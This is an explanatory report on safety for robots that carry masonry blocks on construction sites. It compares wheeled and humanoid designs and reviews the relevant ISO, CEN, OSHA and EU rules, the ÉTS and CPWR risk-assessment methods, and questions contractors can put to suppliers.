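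A wide wheeled base seems the best choice for carrying blocks along a wall. It can still tip if the software's load estimate is wrong, but engineers can calculate the margin against tipping and enforce it with ordinary safety functions. ISO is preparing a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, which excludes those that have to balance to stay upright. That exclusion applies to some wheeled robots too, such as a humanoid torso balancing on two wheels, because they also fall when the power fails.

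A lighter robot helps mainly when its loads are light. The 35 kg G1 releases only about 220 joules when it falls. But if a robot of that weight held the 25 kg block 40 cm in front of it, the combined centre of mass would move 17 cm forward, beyond the toes in the earlier example. Soft covers could reduce the pressure of an impact, though Prather and Keller found that all but two makers covered their robots in hard materials.

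### Waiting for the standard or starting under supervision

The main reason to wait for ISO 25785-1 is that buyers currently have no agreed way to check a maker's claim that a humanoid stops safely. Two makers can test on different floors, with different pushes and loads, and both advertise a stable robot. Workers would bear the risk. Prather and Keller say that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people.

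However, the same report recommends gaining more experience with humanoids near people and not blocking their use entirely just because no dedicated standard exists. Committees need data on real stops and falls to set sensible limits, and laboratories produce little of that data. Waiting until 2028 may also not provide an answer for loaded robots, because Part 2 could take longer.

Supervised use is reasonable now if supervision means keeping people out of range. A supervisor with an emergency stop button offers little protection, because pressing the button can't prevent a fall and will cause one if it cuts the power. A company could run a humanoid behind a fence, start with light loads, record every stop and fall, and have the robot sit before anyone enters. These precautions would not justify putting a humanoid with a 25 kg block beside a mason. The published stopping trials used a one-inch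 cube, and a wheeled robot can do the same job without balancing.

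## What building sites require

A wheeled robot is the better choice for carrying blocks, but its safety calculations assume that the wheels stand on level ground, that the scaffold stays half a metre away, and that anyone nearby knows how the robot behaves. On a building site, all three conditions can stop holding within a morning, whereas a factory can maintain them for years.

### Factory conditions that a site takes away

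In a factory cell, the integrator can measure the clearances once because the walls don't move, but on a building site the work itself changes the layout. *Robotic construction system for shotcrete digitization and automation* (2025), a guidance document from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), points this out for large projects. The masonry robot's main protection against clamping is half a metre of free space, which disappears when someone unloads a pallet there. Fixed objects near a robot can be deadly. OSHA lists a 1984 NIOSH publication about a maintenance worker whom a robot pinned against a steel safety pole, and scaffolds are made of similar poles.

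The wall the robot is building can also hide workers from it. By the afternoon the wall may be chest-high, and a scanner at shin height can't detect anyone behind it. A mason who walks round the end of the wall may first come into view a metre away, but the loaded arm moving at 1.0 m/s needs 1.57 m of separation before allowances. The safety controller has to treat the hidden area as occupied and slow the arm near the end of the wall.

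Uneven ground reduces a robot's margin against tipping. In the earlier example, the robot holding the heavier block at full reach had a margin of about 80 newton metres. If the platform's own centre of gravity is 0.4 m above the ground, a tilt of 2.4 degrees towards the wall removes that margin, and the robot tips over while standing still. With wheels 1.1 m apart, the ground under one side has to sink 5 cm to cause that tilt.

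Mud also makes the platform take longer to stop. Suppose it drives down a five-degree slope at 0.4 m/s and the coefficient of friction is only 0.15. The brakes then slow it at 0.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², so it stops in 0.66 seconds instead of 0.2. The separation distance grows by about 80 cm, nearly all of it because the mason keeps walking during the extra time. If the platform leans forward five degrees, a scanner 20 cm above the ground also detects the ground 2.3 m ahead and stops the robot. A few hours of these false stops would tempt someone to shorten the protective field.

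Factory managers know who enters a robot's cell and can train them, but on a building site electricians, delivery drivers and surveyors walk past the robot, and most of them have never read its instructions. They can also raise the required performance level if they come within the arm's reach. The argument for PL d instead of PL e depended on the mason entering that area no more than once every 15 minutes. ISO 13849-1 counts everyone's entries, so if the mason enters twice an hour and other workers enter three times in total, the average is one entry every 12 minutes and the requirement returns to PL e.

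Sensors on a site rarely stay where the integrator put them. A light curtain on a tripod may stand at the calculated safety distance of 1.25 m until a labourer moves it 30 cm to get a wheelbarrow through. Its electronics still work, so self-tests don't detect the change. Sensors on the robot avoid this problem, but the load obstructs their view and dust settles on them.

Lastly, the general contractor, the masonry firm, the robot hire company and the scaffolder each control part of a building site, whereas a single factory employer can decide who restarts the robot and who holds the key to its power switch. The scaffolder may move a pole into the space the robot needs without knowing that it has to stay clear.

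### Standards written for other machines

None of the main published standards covers the masonry robot as a whole, so its maker has to combine several, each written for a different machine.

| Standard | What it covers | Gap for the masonry robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their applications | Part 1 leaves out the hazards of moving the arm's base |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Covers driving in prepared zones, but not an arm swinging a block |
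| ISO 17757 | Autonomous earth-moving and mining machines | Relies heavily on controlling access to the machines' operating zone |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, in the 2014 edition | Allows close contact with people, but not for industrial work |
| ANSI/RIA R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, including those with arms | Written for industrial facilities |

A maker could take the arm's safety functions from ISO 10218 and the platform's driving rules from ISO 3691-4. This still leaves hazards that arise only when the arm and platform work together, such as the arm swinging forward while the platform drives or the platform tipping when it brakes with the arm extended. The maker has to cover these in a risk assessment under ISO 12100.

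ISO 17757 doesn't cover the masonry robot, but its idea of a zone that nobody may enter while the machine is working is useful here. The robot can do much of the block-carrying without the mason. If it distributes blocks along the wall inside such a zone during breaks, it can move faster, and it only has to carry them short distances when the mason returns.

Several standards in preparation may narrow the gaps. Like ISO 25785-1, ISO's working draft *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* applies only to workplaces closed to the public. This excludes repairs on an open pavement but seems to include fenced building sites. Both projects leave the integration of robots into a particular application to a separate Part 2.

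Another working draft, still at an early stage in April 2026, covers safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. According to ISO, it excludes industrial robots that already fall under ISO 10218, as well as use in extreme climates or potentially explosive dust. A maker whose robot works through a hard winter will therefore need additional evidence.

The US standards body ASTM is preparing a construction guide, *New Guide for Robotics, Automation, and Autonomous Systems*, that will address risk assessment and levels of human-robot interaction for machines that build by extruding material, such as concrete printers. A robot that stacks finished blocks appears to be outside its scope. The need for guidelines on open sites is "urgent" according to the NIOSH collision study of carried blocks, as Construction Briefing reported, and these drafts only partly meet it.

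### CWA 18303 and its list of site risks

The CEN document, CWA 18303, is a workshop agreement. A group of interested parties can write one faster than a standard, but it does not have a standard's status. It came out of RoBétArmé, an EU-funded project on robots that spray concrete. Its participants included the robot maker Robotnik, the engineering firm Arup and INAIL, Italy's workers' compensation institute.

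The project has two wheeled robots with arms. One scans the structure and repairs steel reinforcement, and the other sprays concrete and smooths the surface. Because dust and obstructions severely limit the camera's view, the developers used deep reinforcement learning, among other methods, to guide the spray nozzle. CWA 18303 therefore describes a learned controller intended for building sites, but CEN states that the agreement does not cover safety requirements for such robots.

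Its annex is still useful for planning a site. It lists 25 risks across six work areas: the outer site, tunnels, utility tunnels, retaining walls, piles and beams. The annex does not cover ordinary block walls, but several of the risks directly affect the masonry robot's safeguards.

| Risk in the annex | Example given | Effect on the masonry robot |
|---|---|---|
| Overturning | Unstable soil, steep routes, buried utilities | The ground can give way under a robot that was level |
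| Slips and trips | Mud, steel bars lying on the ground | A falling mason can approach faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s |
| Falls from height | Unprotected edges of excavations | Stepping back from the arm can end in a fall |
| Dust | Excavation, demolition, concrete work | Camera and scanner can lose sight of the mason together |
| Noise | Earth-moving machines, power tools | Nobody hears the robot's warning signal |

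CEN gives no probabilities or severities and bases the annex on hypothetical work areas, because the project had not identified a specific site. Most of the risks in the annex would exist without a robot, and the robot's own risks are in a separate spreadsheet. A contractor can use the annex as a reminder of what to look for but still has to assess each risk on the actual site.

The tests for the robots themselves are more specific. The emergency stop must halt the platform, the arm and the tool, and work may resume only after a reset. The mechanical brakes must engage when someone presses the emergency stop or the battery runs out, and must hold the platform on a slope. These checks make sense for the masonry robot too, provided that halting the tool doesn't open the gripper. However, a moving platform only has to stop safely "depending on the floor condition", with no maximum stopping distance.

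CEN also considers wheels a significant limitation in mud and water. It suggests tracks for pile work and advises an additional servo brake for steep ramps. Tracks would help the masonry robot too, but it could still tip if the ground under one track gave way.

### The ÉTS method for assessing a site robot

Researchers at the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS), an engineering school in Montréal, developed a more complete method. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues, 2025) describes how they applied it to a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled research robot, on a site run by the contractor Pomerleau. They presented a short version of the paper in December 2021, and the 2025 text still refers to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218.

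The method begins with planning, in which the contractor clarifies the legal position, the purpose of the robot and the changes it will bring to the work. The assessors then collect information through questionnaires, interviews and site visits. They describe the robot and its surroundings, list everything that could cause harm, and score each danger on four scales:

| Parameter | Scores |
|---|---|
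| Severity (G) | 1 minor, 2 major |
| Exposure (F) | 1 rare, 2 frequent |
| Probability of occurrence (O) | 1 very low, 2 low, 3 high |
| Avoidance (P) | 1 possible, 2 impossible |

A flow chart converts the four scores into a risk index from 1 to 6. The assessors choose measures for the dangers with a high index and then score every danger again, because a measure may create a new one. The ÉTS index determines which dangers to deal with first. The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 uses similar criteria, but its result is how reliable a safety function must be.

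For the site itself, Belzile and colleagues recommended eight steps:

1. Check that the robot complies with the robot safety standards.
2. Introduce it to the workers and supervisors.
3. Present the plan to the safety regulator and inform the unions.
4. Map the site, check that the ground is flat and test the sensors.
5. Assess the risks.
6. Choose the measures.
7. Rehearse situations on site with the robot and correct any shortcomings.
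8. Check the measures during operation, using tests and feedback from workers.

Introducing the robot before the risk assessment is a good idea, because the workers can then point out dangers that the assessors would miss.

The assessors scored 20 dangers. Four received the highest index, 6: a worker tripping in surprise, a vehicle or worker crushing the robot, an unexpected component failure, and obstacles on the ground. The measures against these were fairly simple, such as a warning sound or a small flag, marked traffic lanes, preventive maintenance and better ground. A collision between the moving robot and a worker had an index of 5, and the measures against it were obstacle sensors and a safety distance. After all the measures, the index was 1 for 18 dangers and 2 for the other two.

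These final figures are less reassuring than they look, because the same scores do not always give the same index. A danger with minor severity, rare exposure, low probability and possible avoidance has an index of 2 or 4 before the measures, depending on the row, and 1 afterwards. For confused cables, the index falls from 4 to 1 although none of the four scores changes. The figures are also estimates, since the study does not report how often the robot came too close to someone before or after the measures.

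Another problem is that the assessors lowered the severity of collisions from major to minor after adding sensors and a safety distance. These measures make a collision less likely but don't reduce the harm if one happens. The mistake matters little for a Jackal, which weighs about 17 kg, the same as the lighter of the masonry robot's blocks, but it would be serious for a robot that weighs 300 kg with its load.

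### Scoring the masonry robot

The scheme works better for the masonry robot if the assessors keep all four scores visible and change only those that a measure affects. The scores below are judgements for the hypothetical robot.

| Danger | Before | Main measure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block strikes the mason | G2 F2 O3 P2 | Robot and mason on opposite sides, protective stop | G2 F1 O1 P2 |
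| Gripper drops the block | G2 F2 O2 P2 | Self-locking jaws, nobody under the load | G2 F1 O1 P2 |
| Robot tips over on soft ground | G2 F2 O3 P2 | Compacted track, tilt limit with automatic stop | G2 F2 O1 P2 |
| Robot restarts during a repair | G2 F1 O3 P2 | Power locked off, manual reset with a full view | G2 F1 O1 P2 |
| Mason steps back off an edge | G2 F2 O2 P2 | Guardrail behind the mason | G2 F2 O1 P2 |

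The severity stays major in every row, whereas all 20 final scores in the Jackal study are based on a minor injury. Carrying the block low does not justify a lower severity for a dropped block, because a hand or an unprotected part of the foot may be under it.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from lowering the probability to "very low". For the protective stop, the maker has to support that score with a performance level that covers the whole chain from scanner to brakes. For the tilt limit, someone also has to test the ground, because even a perfect sensor can't keep a robot from tipping if the soil collapses faster than the arm can retract. The guardrail is the easiest of these measures to verify because it needs no electronics.

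A learned controller mainly affects the risk scores that assessors assign before they account for safety measures. They have no basis for rating its errors as rare, so they should start by rating the likelihood of errors as "high". In the Jackal study, loading an incorrect program had a risk index of only 2. On the masonry robot, loading the wrong version of a trained model could change every movement, so the same hazard would deserve a much higher index.

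### A planning protocol for each task

A second method comes from a US project, *Assessing Safety Risks of Human-Robot Interaction* (Nnaji, Gambatese and Okpala, 2021), which CPWR, a construction research centre, published with NIOSH funding. The summary in the archive of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lists 40 hazards in seven groups, including human factors, control, unauthorised access and power systems. It also offers 22 preventive strategies and ready-made hazard analyses for bricklaying, drywall installation and concrete grinding.

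Nnaji, Albeaino and Okpala, in *Development and Evaluation of an E-Tool for Human-Robot Interaction Safety Risk Assessment*, describe how the ratings came about and turn them into a web application. A panel of 29 experts, 12 from industry and 17 from universities, rated the hazards over three rounds. For each hazard, the risk is

*unit risk = frequency × severity*

where the frequency is the number of incidents per worker-hour and the severity ranges from a near miss to a serious injury. The product places the hazard in one of four classes, from low to extremely high risk.

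A foreman planning the day's work selects the task and the type of robot. The application then shows the hazards for that combination, and the foreman can select a hazard to see the measures that the experts matched to it. The foreman adds the relevant measures to the usual job hazard analysis, a step-by-step review of a task and its dangers. This takes much less preparation than the ÉTS method, so a crew could repeat it whenever the layout changes.

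For an automated bricklaying robot, the panel rated five hazards as high risk: faulty equipment, entry into the robot's protected area, malfunctioning controls, mechanical failure and electrical hazards. For a remotely operated one, the list also includes operator errors, bad weather, collisions and a poor equipment layout. Both lists apply to the masonry robot, because it works automatically but drives around in the open. Neither list includes a dropped load. The panel rated software error as a high risk for automated robots in drywall and grinding work but not in bricklaying. A planner should still treat it as a high risk for a bricklaying robot with a learned controller.

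The frequency scale is also too coarse for safety functions. Its lowest step is one incident in ten years, or 0.000044 per worker-hour, which is 44 times the upper limit of PL d. The worse case in the fleet example, in which the mason comes to clear a fault, had 0.0000075 injuries per hour, which would fall below the scale. A crew can use the protocol as a reminder that someone may enter the protected area, but can't use it to determine whether the stop that protects this person is reliable enough.

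The experts prefer measures such as periodic training with spot checks, regular inspections by a skilled technician, clear instructions and a say for employees in safety decisions. Most of these belong to the last step in ISO 12100's order, after design and safeguards, and Nnaji and colleagues acknowledge that measures from earlier steps protect workers better. Nine construction and safety professionals rated the application between 6.89 and 8.67 out of 9, with the lowest score for ease of use on construction projects. These ratings measure satisfaction, not injuries, and the researchers leave the views of frontline workers to later studies.

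### Employers' duties on a shared site

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA's September 2021 manual on robots is guidance and creates no new duties, but it makes it hard for an employer to argue that being struck by a robot is not a recognised hazard. NIOSH's *OSHA alliance provides important workplace safety updates for technical guide* (2022), which announced the manual, noted that robots were becoming more collaborative and mobile. FMLink's *How to safely work with industrial robot systems, from OSHA and NIOSH* reported that the head of OSHA at the time said employers have to assess the hazards of such new applications.

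The general duty clause covers only an employer's own employees. If only other firms' workers are in danger, OSHA's policy for sites with several employers allows it to cite a general contractor who controls the site for breaches of specific standards, but not under the general duty clause. There is no robot standard, so the general contractor's duties depend largely on the ordinary construction rules, which require regular inspections by a competent person, instruction in recognising hazards, and qualified equipment operators.

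One of these rules, OSHA's limited access zone for masonry walls, suits the masonry robot particularly well. While a wall is going up, the zone must run along its unscaffolded side and be as wide as the wall's planned height plus four feet (1.2 m). Only workers who are building the wall may enter. A 2.4 m wall needs a 3.6 m zone, which is wider than the loaded arm's separation distance of about 2.5 m. The rule is meant to protect people if the wall collapses, but it would also keep other trades away from a robot working on that side. It would not protect the masons from the robot, because they are allowed inside the zone.

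In Europe, Directive 92/57/EEC on temporary and mobile construction sites addresses the shared workplace more directly. If more than one contractor is present, the client or project supervisor must appoint safety coordinators, and a safety and health plan must exist before the site is set up. The plan is the obvious place to record the robot's zone, its working hours and who may restart it. The coordinator can also require the scaffolder to report changes near the robot. Each employer remains responsible for its own workers, and the Machinery Regulation governs the robot as a product.

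Quebec's construction safety code has no specific provisions for robots, but Belzile and colleagues identify several articles that apply. The project manager has to plan vehicle traffic, restrict reversing and inform everyone who will move around the site. Vehicles need effective brakes and a warning sound louder than the site noise. The code also requires the horn to be within the driver's reach, which fits autonomous robots poorly because they have no driver. Belzile and colleagues conclude that every worker near the robot must wear high-visibility clothing, but the article they cite concerns the people who direct traffic. High-visibility clothing is still sensible, as long as the safeguard also detects workers who aren't wearing it.

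Japan's transport ministry published safety rules for automated construction in 2024. They mainly concern heavy machines, and their central measure is to keep people out of the area where the machines work automatically. This is probably the safest way to use any load-carrying robot. But a mason who has to spread mortar between blocks can't stay out of the area all day, so the masonry robot would need fixed periods for carrying and for joint work.

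### Robots on sites today

Many robots on building sites are inspection robots, which take pictures or measurements. Their good safety record is weak evidence about robots that carry blocks, because an inspection robot has no load to drop and can usually keep its distance from people without losing much working time. It can still trip someone or distract a worker on a ladder, and Belzile and colleagues count distraction among the indirect hazards.

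| Robot | Work | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Clearpath Jackal | Site surveys | Researchers assessed its use on a site in Montréal |
| Semi-Automated Mason | Lays bricks with a masonry crew | Contractors can buy or lease it |
| RoBétArmé robots | Repair steel and spray concrete | A research project developed them for trials on several types of site |
| Shimizu's humanoids | Trials of construction tasks | The Japanese contractor is testing them |
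| All3's four-legged robot | Handling loads | The company has announced it for 2027 |

The Semi-Automated Mason is the closest to the masonry robot, but it handles bricks, which weigh a small fraction of a 25 kg block. Contractors can lease it, but that doesn't show how often its safeguards fail.

Shimizu's trials deserve more weight than All3's announcement, because a contractor's trial can produce data on stopping distances, near misses and workers' complaints that would help others judge the technology. All3 has only said what it intends to sell. Its robot will also have to carry loads while walking on legs, so a buyer should ask what happens to the robot and its load if the power fails mid-step. Until there are independent measurements, a site manager should treat both the announced date and the carrying ability as the maker's claims.

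### What a contractor should ask for

Before the masonry robot or a similar machine carries loads beside people, the contractor should ask the supplier and the other firms on site for the following:

1. **A risk assessment for this site**, with the name of the firm acting as integrator. OSHA's manual expects the integrator to make sure that someone completes it before the robot goes into service.
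2. **A list of the standards the maker applied and the hazards each one leaves out.** Belzile and colleagues make compliance the first step of a deployment, but compliance with ISO 10218-1 alone doesn't cover driving.
3. **The performance level of the protective stop**, calculated under ISO 13849-1 for the whole chain, including the brakes. If it is below PL e and people work within reach all day, the supplier should explain why.
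4. **Stopping times and distances with the heaviest load on the worst ground the robot will use.** CEN requires a safe stop that takes account of the floor, and the contractor should insist on a figure in metres.
5. **A test of the separation distance on site.** CEN (2022) provides an example of a test protocol for a mobile platform.
6. **A speed limit that a safety function enforces**, based on the loaded robot's effective mass. The speeds in the NIOSH study by Cheng and colleagues are too high for a block that an arm is holding.
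7. **Proof that the brakes hold on a slope and engage when the battery is empty**, as CEN specifies, and that the gripper keeps hold of the block in both cases.
8. **Limits for tilt, mud, rain, temperature and dust**, and the name of the person who stops work when conditions exceed them. ISO's draft of common robot requirements leaves out extreme climates, so a general certificate may not cover them.
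9. **A traffic plan that shows the robot's routes and the areas closed to other trades.** Quebec's code requires such a plan for site vehicles, and Belzile and colleagues include mobile robots in it.
10. **A procedure for clearing faults and restarting.** Nnaji and colleagues rate entry into the protected area as a high risk for automated bricklaying, and most of the injuries in the fleet example happened when the mason came to clear a fault.
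11. **An inspection and maintenance plan specific to the robot.** Nnaji and colleagues want it to include the inspection intervals, the inspectors' qualifications, spare parts and contacts for support.
12. **The version of the trained model, and notice before anyone changes it.** Under ISO 10218-2, as Nelson Shea describes a robot application, a retrained model changes the application and calls for a review of the risk assessment.
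13. **A rehearsal with the people who will work there**, as in the seventh step of the ÉTS method. It should use the heaviest block and include someone walking round the end of the wall, with a dummy in that person's place until the robot has stopped in time on every run.
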